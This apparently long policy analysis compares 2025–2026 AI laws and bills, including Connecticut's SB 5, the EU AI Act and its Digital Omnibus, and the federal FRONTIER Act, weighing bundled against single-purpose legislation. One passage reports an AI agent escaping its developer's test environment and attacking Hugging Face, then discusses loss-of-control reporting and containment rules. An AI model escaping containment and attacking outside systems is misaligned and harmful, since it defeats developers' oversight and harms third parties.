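Lamont, Attorney General William Tong and Maroney worked together on the 2026 legislation, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). The bill went to committee on February 4 and passed both chambers by May 1. After the General Law Committee approved it, it also had to go through the Judiciary and Appropriations committees in turn. Each approved it within two days, and the two referrals took 12 days in total. A single-subject bill might have needed the same referrals if it set penalties and required new staff.

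On April 21 Maroney replaced the bill's entire text with a strike-all amendment. The Senate adopted the amendment and passed the bill the same day, 32 to 4, after hours of debate (PPC Land, *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*, 2026). The House agreed on May 1, reportedly by 131 to 17.

The amendment removed six sets of provisions and added ten, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). Some of these changes look like substitutions. For example, a study of AI's effect on jobs replaced a workforce research hub, and the pilot for independent verification organizations replaced a "safe harbor" program that would have relaxed some rules for qualifying companies. But the Senate also added all of the rules on minors and social media, and new rules on how state agencies use AI. The bill therefore gained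 subjects on the day it first passed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every added goal makes passage less likely.

Legislators also weakened parts of the bill before passing it. As introduced, it would have made certain uses of hiring software an unlawful discriminatory practice and kept AI from impairing state employees' collective bargaining agreements. The final act drops the bargaining rule. On discrimination, it only bars employers from using the software as a defense and provides that a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Employers also lost a protection, because an earlier version had treated such testing as a defense.

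In testimony on the bill that March, CCIA (2026) complained that vague definitions would cover ordinary tools such as customer-service chat. Customer service is one of seven exclusions from the final act's definition of an AI companion. According to a news story that the state's hospital association reposted in *Daily News Clip* (2026), people argued less about whether to regulate AI than about technical provisions. Like most of the objections in Colorado, these concerned what the bill covered and how heavy its requirements were.

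### Which duties became lighter

Perhaps Connecticut could cover so many subjects only because it required so little on each. The frontier provisions fit that explanation best. They use terms from California's SB 53, including "large frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk", but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they don't require published safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports. They do protect employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of California's, though the companies covered may have more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general can also ask a court to order compliance and recover the cost of the case.

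The employment rules also became lighter, and require neither bias audits nor risk assessments. Davis Polk thinks the notice Connecticut requires before a decision is arguably broader than those in Colorado and California. But a longer notice is a much smaller burden than a yearly assessment.

The rules that protect children don't fit the explanation. Davis Polk finds that Connecticut's chatbot rules for minors go further than California's, and that its two-step response to signs of suicide risk goes further than both California's and New York's. California is stricter in letting people harmed by a violation sue, while in Connecticut only the attorney general can enforce the chatbot rules. The social media rules are among the strictest in the act. At a minor's first visit each day, a platform must show a health warning that covers at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds. The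 act also sets a default limit of one hour, which Future of Privacy Forum calls a novel step. The social media rules also allow private lawsuits.

These duties are not light, so bundling doesn't seem to have forced legislators to weaken everything. Each part of the act seems to be about as strict as its own politics allowed. Lamont's published remarks on signing the act were mostly about children and social media. His earlier veto threats had concerned innovation, and the act requires least of the employers and AI developers most likely to raise that concern. The frontier rules may also be light because California and New York had already passed fuller ones, and a safety framework that a developer publishes for California is also available to readers in Connecticut.

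### Vote trading and single-subject rules

Omnibus bills encourage logrolling, in which legislators trade votes so that provisions without a majority of their own pass together. Suppose a legislature has three equal groups, and each wants a provision that benefits it by 5 and harms each of the other groups by 2. Each provision would fail two to one on its own, but a bill containing all three gives every group a net gain of 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so they all vote for it.

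If each of the other two groups loses 3 from a provision, it does more harm than good, because one group gains 5 while the others lose 6 in total. Two groups can still trade votes so that each gains 5 − 3 = 2 and the third loses 6. The bill then passes by two groups to one, even though it leaves constituents worse off overall. Vote trading can help minorities get things they badly need, but it can also let a majority impose losses on everyone else, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the vote on the final bundle.

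There is little evidence that SB 5 depended on such trades. Showing that it did would require identifying a part that lacked a majority by itself. It isn't clear that the social media rules lacked one. A separate House bill contained much the same rules, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5037* (2026). That bill apparently passed neither chamber, since it isn't in the legislature's *List of Bills Passed as of June 6* (2026), which includes bills that passed only one. But the House had no reason to vote on it once the Senate had put its contents into SB 5. The AI provisions didn't obviously lack votes either, since the Senate had passed more demanding ones in 2024 and 2025.

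The earlier bills had lacked Governor Lamont's consent. If there was a trade, it was most likely between Maroney and Lamont, with lighter rules on automated decisions exchanged for the social media rules. This is a guess based on the timing and on what Lamont chose to emphasize. The two men may simply have agreed on both subjects by 2026.

More than forty state constitutions have a single-subject rule, which is meant to limit logrolling by confining each bill to one subject. Many also require the title to express that subject. The rules are also meant to limit riders, which are provisions that would fail alone and that legislators therefore attach to a popular bill. In *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006), the legal scholar Michael Gilbert argued that riders are worse than logrolls because the popular bill would have passed anyway, so its supporters get nothing in return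 for the rider.

Connecticut's constitution has no single-subject rule, so its legislature could put layoff notices, teacher training and an inventory of state software into "An Act Concerning Online Safety". California, Colorado and Illinois have such a rule, while New York's applies only to private and local bills. This difference may help explain why California passed separate laws on frontier models and companion chatbots, and why Colorado did the same for hiring software and chatbots.

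But a single-subject rule probably wouldn't have stopped Connecticut from passing most of SB 5. Courts usually ask only whether a bill's provisions reasonably relate to one another, and a legislature can call the subject "artificial intelligence". Texas has a single-subject rule and still passed its multi-purpose AI act in 2025. The rule might have excluded Connecticut's social media section, since social media existed long before most of the AI in the act. Legislators can also separate subjects without such a rule. Connecticut put its new privacy rules in a separate bill, SB 4, which Lamont signed on the same day as SB 5.

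### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act took effect on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin on different dates. The act's four main parts sort AI by level of risk or type of system.

The first bans certain practices, such as scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The second regulates high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the act, such as choosing employees, grading students or deciding who gets credit. Others are parts of products, such as medical devices and elevators, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The Hartford hospital's supplier will therefore have to do much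 more in Europe than in Connecticut.

The transparency part requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-made content. The last part covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in recent US laws.

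The AI Act's duties on the largest models are heavier than those in California's SB 53, even though the Act is much broader. SB 53 lets each company decide how to manage catastrophic risk, while the AI Act requires companies to reduce it. The European Commission can also fine a model developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. An omnibus law can therefore include strong rules for frontier models, although Connecticut's are weak.

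Disagreement over the rules on general-purpose models nearly prevented the AI Act from passing. The Commission's April 2021 proposal didn't include these rules, and legislators added them as the models became more capable. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. For several weeks the whole act was in doubt, including the bans and high-risk rules that had been under negotiation for more than two years. Negotiators reached a deal that December by writing lighter rules for most models and stricter ones for those posing systemic risk. As Klein would expect, an added goal endangered the older ones, although here the frontier rules put the rules on ordinary uses at risk.

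### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules depend on technical standards, which explain how a company can meet the law's general requirements. European standards bodies were supposed to finish them in 2025 but fell far behind. The Commission also missed its deadline of February 2, 2026, for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Without these documents, companies would have had to comply with broad requirements whose meaning was still uncertain.

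The Commission proposed a delay on November 19, 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus. It put the changes to the AI Act in a separate proposal from the changes to privacy and data law, so that a dispute over privacy wouldn't hold up the AI changes. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote of June 16, 2026, on a text already agreed with the member states. That text became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27.

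| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged; two new bans from December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for most systems |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

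*Digital Omnibus on AI*, on the reference site euaiact.com, puts the two delays at 16 and 12 months and notes that the change rolled back nothing already in force. The new bans, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) dates to December 2, cover AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also make it easier for companies to process sensitive personal data when checking for bias. The amendments widen the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

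As of December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the duties on general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk duties don't. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance firm writing before the final text came out, reported that an exception to the transparency rules extended the deadline for labeling output from some generators already on the market.

Bundling delayed the most urgent part of the Digital Omnibus, the postponement of the high-risk duties due to begin on August 2. A one-page text could have postponed them. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreements over the products in Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those products weren't due to come under the rules until August 2027. The final text also amends the EU's machinery regulation, which the Commission hadn't proposed changing. The postponement came six days before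 the deadline. If the talks had lasted another month, companies would have been legally bound by duties that nearly everyone involved had agreed to delay.

### Whether the high-risk rules held back the rules on models

The late standards for high-risk systems don't seem to have delayed the rules on general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule on August 2, 2025. That July, the heads of more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules while keeping the date for models.

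The rules on models could go ahead because they don't rely on the same standards as the high-risk rules. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. The experts finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and the AI Office enforces the rules on models, so the two sets of rules mostly rely on different staff as well as different documents.

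They aren't completely separate. The Commission had to write the high-risk guidelines while also overseeing the code for models, and the guidelines came late. Work on models may have distracted the Commission from the guidelines, though the missing standards would have caused a delay anyway. The dispute over Annex I also delayed the AI Office's wider powers by a few weeks at most, because both were in the same amending law.

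The rules on models have also been slow to take full effect, for reasons unrelated to high-risk systems. The act gave the Commission the power to fine model developers only from August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, and gave developers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. Legislators wrote both delays into the original act, and a separate law on general-purpose models could have included them too.

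### Bundled laws at the three gates

The strongest evidence against bundling comes from the first of the three gates, where a bill's provisions must pass together. Lamont's objections to the high-risk rules stopped everything else in Maroney's 2025 bill, and in Europe a dispute over models endangered the high-risk rules. In each case, though, negotiators lightened or dropped the disputed duties, and most of the other purposes survived. Critics who want a bundle to pass may therefore do better to find the provision its most powerful opponent can't accept than to cut the number of subjects.

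Neither law makes all its topics wait for a single body to write rules. The EU divided the work among different bodies. Connecticut wrote most duties for private companies in enough detail that they can take effect without agency rules, but this has left some terms unclear. For example, chatbot companies must use "evidence-based methods" to detect a risk of suicide, a term that the Future of Privacy Forum points out the act never defines.

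Connecticut also gave much of the enforcement to one office, the attorney general's. The Office of Fiscal Analysis expects Attorney General William Tong to need seven new employees to enforce the rules on subscriptions, whistleblowers, chatbots, employment software and synthetic content. These employees may face the multitask problem, because checking that a company has posted its suicide protocol is much easier than finding out whether it works. Five separate statutes would create the same problem if the same seven people enforced them.

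Separate start dates have made the most difference at the third gate. When the standards for high-risk systems came late, the EU could postpone those duties without changing the bans or the rules on models. Connecticut can do the same if its social media rules run into legal trouble. That is a real possibility, because a court recently blocked a similar time limit in Virginia. Colorado's 2024 law had a single start date, so when legislators needed more time to argue about impact assessments, they also postponed a rejected applicant's right to an explanation.

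## From omnibus drafts to a single-purpose bill in Congress

Klein aimed his complaint at liberals, but one of the longest AI bills of 2026 came from a conservative Republican. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a 291-page draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It combined rules on children's online safety, copyright, and people's right to control AI copies of their voices and faces. It would also have repealed Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The draft would have required audits of AI systems for bias and set up federal tests of advanced AI.

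Most of these subjects could be handled in separate bills. Repealing Section 230, for example, would change the law even for websites that use no AI. A senator who wanted the tests of advanced AI but thought the repeal reckless would have had to accept both or neither. The complaint about overloading isn't limited to one side, as the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also called the draft a disaster.

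### Why Blackburn bundled

A fight the year before helps explain Blackburn's choice of subjects. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's tax and spending bill. Senators then tied the moratorium to broadband money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought one version probably put the whole $42.5 billion BEAD broadband program at stake. The Biden administration had already added its own goals to BEAD, and Republicans nearly added one of theirs.

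After a backlash, Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a compromise with a five-year moratorium. The trade group TechNet welcomed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that it could lead to a mass of lawsuits and create a different kind of patchwork. Blackburn then turned against her own amendment, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" and that Congress should pass federal laws on children's safety and privacy before it blocked state ones. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, then passed the rest of the bill.

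That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the tax bill became law three days after the vote, which shows that a separable provision does little harm to a bill if leaders are willing to drop it.

Blackburn's 2026 draft included much of what she had said was missing. It combined a national AI standard with protections for children and artists, and its bias audits addressed the concerns of conservatives who think AI systems disfavor them. Each of these subjects could have been a separate bill, but she treated them as conditions for preemption.

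### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page bipartisan draft known as the Great American AI Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 45 sections after the short title, in four titles:

| Title | Sections | Main contents | Separable from the frontier rules? |
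|---|---|---|---|
| I. Frontier AI governance | 11 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, whistleblowers, preemption; also fraud penalties and a study of censorship | The main duties, no; the fraud penalties and the study, yes |
| II. Workforce | 22 | AI education, labor statistics, layoff notices, employment forecasts | Yes |
| III. Cybersecurity | 3 | Sharing of threat information, grants for open-source software | Mostly |
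| IV. Research and international cooperation | 9 | Testing facilities, public data, computing for researchers, technical standards | Mostly |

Almost half the sections were about education and work. An employer planning a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor" would have had to say so in its 60-day notice and estimate the percentage of job losses caused by AI. The Labor Department would have forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. Title II's forecasts depend on the new labor statistics in the same title, so those sections belong together, but none of them depends on disclosures from frontier developers. Audits of frontier models have even less apparent connection to Title IV's federal review of liquid cooling in data centers.

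Two provisions outside Title I are harder to detach from it. The first would have required large developers to give the maintainers of important open-source software access to their models, so that the maintainers could look for security flaws. It relies on Title I's definition of a large developer. The second, the testing facilities in Title IV, might also have helped the government check what companies reported.

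McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft incorporated several existing bipartisan AI bills, which is strong evidence that those parts could stand alone. The law firm also told its clients that most companies using AI would not face the frontier requirements, which applied mainly to developers. The draft therefore had many purposes but fairly narrow coverage. Most of its extra provisions directed agencies to run grants, studies and surveys, and required little of private companies.

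The extra provisions probably wouldn't have delayed the frontier rules after passage, because other agencies would have handled most of them. The National Science Foundation would have run the education grants, and the Labor Department would have produced the forecasts. The main frontier work would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that the draft would have established by statute, with up to $100 million a year.

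### What the objectors objected to

McGuireWoods noted that the House Democrats' commission on AI called the draft inadequate in a statement. Other critics were more specific, objecting most to the three-year preemption of state laws aimed at AI model development.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called preemption the biggest controversy. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, said it was a "non-starter." Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who lead unions of teachers and flight attendants, gave the draft a "hard no," partly because it would block state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's audits but thought states should keep leading.

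Others objected that the duties were too strict or too weak. NetChoice, an industry group, feared that the "aggressive auditing regime" would expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen thought the duties would be "just words on paper" unless the government hired people to enforce them. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

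None of these critics complained about the number of topics, but the topics don't seem to have won the draft much support either. Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, opposed it even though it offered grants to prepare teachers for AI and notice of AI-related layoffs. If the sponsors hoped these provisions would win labor's support for preemption, they offered too little.

Public statements are imperfect evidence, though. Advocates name the clause most likely to rally their allies, while committee leaders can shelve a long bill because it is too much trouble and never say so. A draft covering schools, layoffs, fraud and cybersecurity would probably have gone to at least four House committees, and any of them could have delayed it. The sponsors provided a better test in July, when they removed most of the topics and kept a form of preemption.

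### What the FRONTIER Act kept

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The 74-page bill has one purpose, to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models. The sponsors thought a narrower bill had better prospects. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, called it "a targeted bill" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, another Democrat, said the country needed a bill that "can actually pass this Congress."

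| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | A licensed independent verification organization for every large developer | A yearly audit for large developers; a licensed organization as well for very large ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Emergency orders against a model | Not in the sponsors' summary | Yes |
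| Preemption | State laws aimed at model development, for three years | State duties on three subjects, with no end date |
| Workforce, cybersecurity and research titles | Yes | No |

The frameworks and reports resemble those in California's SB 53, and the yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois's SB 315. An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, but the other outside reviewer, an independent verification organization, would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. It would have to report at least every six months and recommend corrections.

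The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the standard for that judgment. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model's safeguards leave a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million. On a simple reading, the model passes if its expected benefits exceed that amount. A very profitable model could then carry more risk than a less profitable one, and the people exposed to the risk might not be those who gain. SB 53 avoids this problem only because it sets no standard.

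The emergency powers are new as well. If the secretary of commerce makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the department can issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who violates an order owes up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator can go to prison for up to ten years. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

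The sponsors had cut the number of purposes and added weight, so the bill is narrow in its aim but, like SB 1047, demanding.

In narrowing the bill to one purpose, they also cut whistleblower protections that serve that purpose. The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, and given workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back with double back pay. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Auditors could partly make up for this, since they get access to a company's records and staff. But a company has many more employees than auditors, and the auditors may not know which records to request.

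### Whether the FRONTIER Act displaces state law

The bill would preempt less state law than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. They could still regulate how companies use AI, protect children from it, set rules for government purchases and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

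This narrower clause should answer some of the objections from June. The Washington Examiner reported, citing Trahan's office, that the earlier draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so the California law would probably survive. Colorado's law on automated decisions would still impose duties on landlords and employers, but its duties on software firms could be open to challenge if a court narrowly read the exception for laws on AI use.

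The clause is broader in another respect, because it never expires. The June draft would have let states regulate again after three years unless Congress acted, but under the FRONTIER Act, a state that thought the federal rules too weak would have to persuade Congress to change them.

The word "new" also leaves unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws with new obligations, and the ban on enforcement suggests that it could. But California's lawyers could argue that SB 53's duties, in force since January 2026, aren't new. The sponsors said they wanted one national standard, which favors reading the bill to cover existing laws. California's whistleblower rules appear safer, since they bar a company from punishing its employees and don't require it to disclose, audit or report anything.

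State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. Those who opt in would receive reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. If the federal attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state case would have to stop while the federal one went on, so a more aggressive state prosecutor might not get to finish a case.

### The escape and the August attempt

Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said on July 23 that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She was apparently referring to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. California officials later concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

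The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill drops that condition, so loss of control alone would require a report, though the bill doesn't define the phrase. It also removes the injury condition for theft of a model's weights.

Requiring developers to report a model's escape does little to prevent it. Developers would have had to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, but the bill set no standard for containing a model during testing. In August there was an attempt to add containment rules. Such rules would have made the bill more demanding without giving it a second purpose, because escaping human control is one of the catastrophic risks it already covers.

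The bill leaves much of the technical detail to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Within 180 days of enactment, that official would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verification organizations, and criteria for deciding when a company has changed a model enough to need a new report. The office would also have to set up channels for incident reports. Even a single-purpose bill can thus leave one office with a backlog. The sponsors limited the effect of delays by giving the licensed assessments their own start date, one year after the first organization with room for a client is licensed, so slow licensing would not hold up the published frameworks.

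### The bill in December

The narrower bill had not passed the House by December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action as of early September beyond its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. On September 16, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have had a floor vote since.

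Preemption explains the opposition to the June draft better than the number of topics does. Many critics named preemption, and the 2025 moratorium lost 99 to 1 even though it had no workforce title or research grants attached. Removing topics also helped less than it should have if their number had been the main obstacle.

But the July bill's failure to advance could reflect any of several changes, because its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and added emergency powers in the same revision that cut the topics. The bill also had only about five months before the session ended, with an election in the middle. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, all competing for the same hearings and floor time. The evidence shows that cutting a bill to one purpose wasn't enough to pass it quickly, but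 not that the 269-page draft would have done as well.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it with a new number and new committee referrals. Democrats will then control both chambers. That could help the safety duties and hurt the preemption clause, since unions, usually allied with the party, opposed preemption in June. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

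A new bill could well impose heavier requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

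Much of this overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders can already suspend a model's development. The waiting period is different because it would apply without a finding of imminent danger. It would give evaluators time to examine a model before that model shaped its successor, but it would also delay models that turn out to be harmless. All of these proposals serve the same aim as the FRONTIER Act, so adding them would make the bill larger but keep it single-purpose.

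Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a smaller rival could, and a mandatory wait would also apply to its competitors. But the wait would slow Anthropic too, since it relies heavily on its own models to write code. Limiting a bill to one purpose does not answer Sacks's charge, which is about who gains from the law.

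### A permitting bill with AI inside

Critics made a similar charge against a law that fits the abundance agenda far better than any of these AI bills. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure. The Senate passed it in November 2026 with 62 votes. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) announced Trump's signature two days later.

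Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) called the bill "loaded up with giveaways to the AI sector" in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, written for The Nation before the House vote. They used law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a company cash or a credit guarantee, and covert ones, which help it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They considered BAAJA a covert bailout because it would enact many of the AI industry's preferred energy policies and help companies build data centers. Chow (2026) reported in *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center* that environmentalists feared the bill would lead to more data centers powered by gas.

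This reverses the usual everything-bagel story, in which a project collects social goals that its builders don't want. Here the builders' critics suspected that a bill about permits was really meant to help one industry. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer conceded that the bill's text does not require taxpayers to pay for an AI bailout. They relied mainly on the effects the law would have and on other favors the administration had given AI companies, such as looser financial rules for some data-center debt.

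Data centers need a great deal of power, so any law that speeds up the building of power plants and transmission lines will help them, along with the factories and households on the same grid. A law doesn't gain a second purpose because an industry benefits from its main one. The better argument against BAAJA is that faster permits have drawbacks of their own. House Democratic leaders said it gutted the National Environmental Policy Act, undermined tribal sovereignty and removed judicial review. They also complained that it didn't guarantee that the administration would go ahead with low-carbon projects, which amounts to asking for another condition.

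BAAJA passed without that guarantee, with 46 House Democrats voting for it and 165 against. *The new energy permitting bill to feed the AI boom* (Blum, 2026) reports that the bill sped up everything from gas pipelines to solar farms and united the fossil-fuel and clean-power industries behind it. Because both industries benefited from the same procedural change, the sponsors could widen the bill's appeal without adding unrelated subjects.

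## Who must comply and what it costs

Abundance arguments often turn on what a rule costs the people who build and use things. For an AI law, the basic sum is:

total cost = N × c + G

Here N is the number of parties the law covers (its coverage), c is the average cost to each (a rough measure of its weight), and G is what government spends to run the law. The formula doesn't include the number of purposes, though adding a purpose can raise any of the three terms.

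Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier-safety law covers 8 developers and costs each of them $5 million a year, or $40 million in all. An automated-decision law covers 20,000 deployers and costs each of them $10,000 a year, or $200 million in all. The second law costs companies five times as much in total, although each deployer spends only 1/500 as much as each developer.

The total cost doesn't show how hard a law is on any one company. The $5 million is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and the $10,000 is 1 percent for a landlord that takes in $1 million. Estimates of compliance costs also tend to leave out delay. If a rule keeps a useful product off the market for three months, the lost sales and use may matter more than the paperwork.

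### Frontier developers

Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier version of the bill, listed only two companies known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI, even though the revenue threshold was lower then. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use for training, so outsiders have to guess. Brookings also wrongly stated that no model had yet passed the computing threshold.

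Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what these companies spend to comply. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered only the cost to the state. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight new staff. The Government Operations Agency put the cost of the CalCompute consortium at $2.5 million but couldn't break the figure down. The committee had no estimate of the cost of whistleblower cases or of running the computing cluster itself, though it thought either could be significant.

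By those estimates, planning CalCompute would cost the state more than the first year of enforcing the safety duties. Taxpayers, rather than developers, would bear this cost of adding another purpose to the bill.

Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argued that a penalty would more than repay the state. That was plausible when the maximum penalty was $10 million, but under the final maximum the state would need to collect two full penalties a year to cover the Justice Department's $2 million cost. The committee's figures also predate other late amendments, including one that moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so they no longer match the law.

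The extra cost to large developers is probably modest, because the main ones already published safety frameworks. The law also lets a developer include its transparency report in the system card, the technical document usually released with a new model. Illinois's yearly audits will cost more, but there seems to be no public estimate for those either.

### Colorado's fiscal notes

Colorado's estimates also leave out private companies. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), SB 24-205 required no new state money. The state's Judicial Department disagreed, estimating it would need $673,957 and 7.6 full-time jobs in the first year, mostly in probation services. It assumed the law covered any work a computer completed without a person. The legislature's staff thought the definition of AI was narrower and left the department's figure out of the total.

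The courts would have been deployers under the law. This is therefore a rare official estimate of what one deployer might spend. It ranged from nothing to two-thirds of a million dollars, depending mainly on how people read a definition. Private companies faced the same uncertainty, and some may have budgeted for the broader reading.

By May 2025, the law had a small cost to the state. Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2025) calculated that the legislature could cut $60,661 from the Judicial Department's budget if it passed the rewrite it was then considering.

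The replacement law costs the state $56,286, all in its first year and all for the attorney general's rulemaking, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026). The figure is low partly because it counts only what the new law adds. Software companies had built generative AI into many ordinary products since 2024, so staff could no longer assume that the original law did not cover the state's own systems. They assumed instead that the existing budget had enough money for the state to start complying. They also expected companies to obey the law, so there would be few court cases.

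Neither note estimates how many private companies the law binds or what they will spend, and there seems to be no official estimate elsewhere. Since the replacement law also covers small deployers, even the number of companies is hard to guess.

### What California's privacy agency expected

The most detailed official figures on automated decisions come from California, where the privacy agency had to publish an economic assessment of its rules. The rules themselves bundle duties on automated decisions with cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and changes to older privacy rules.

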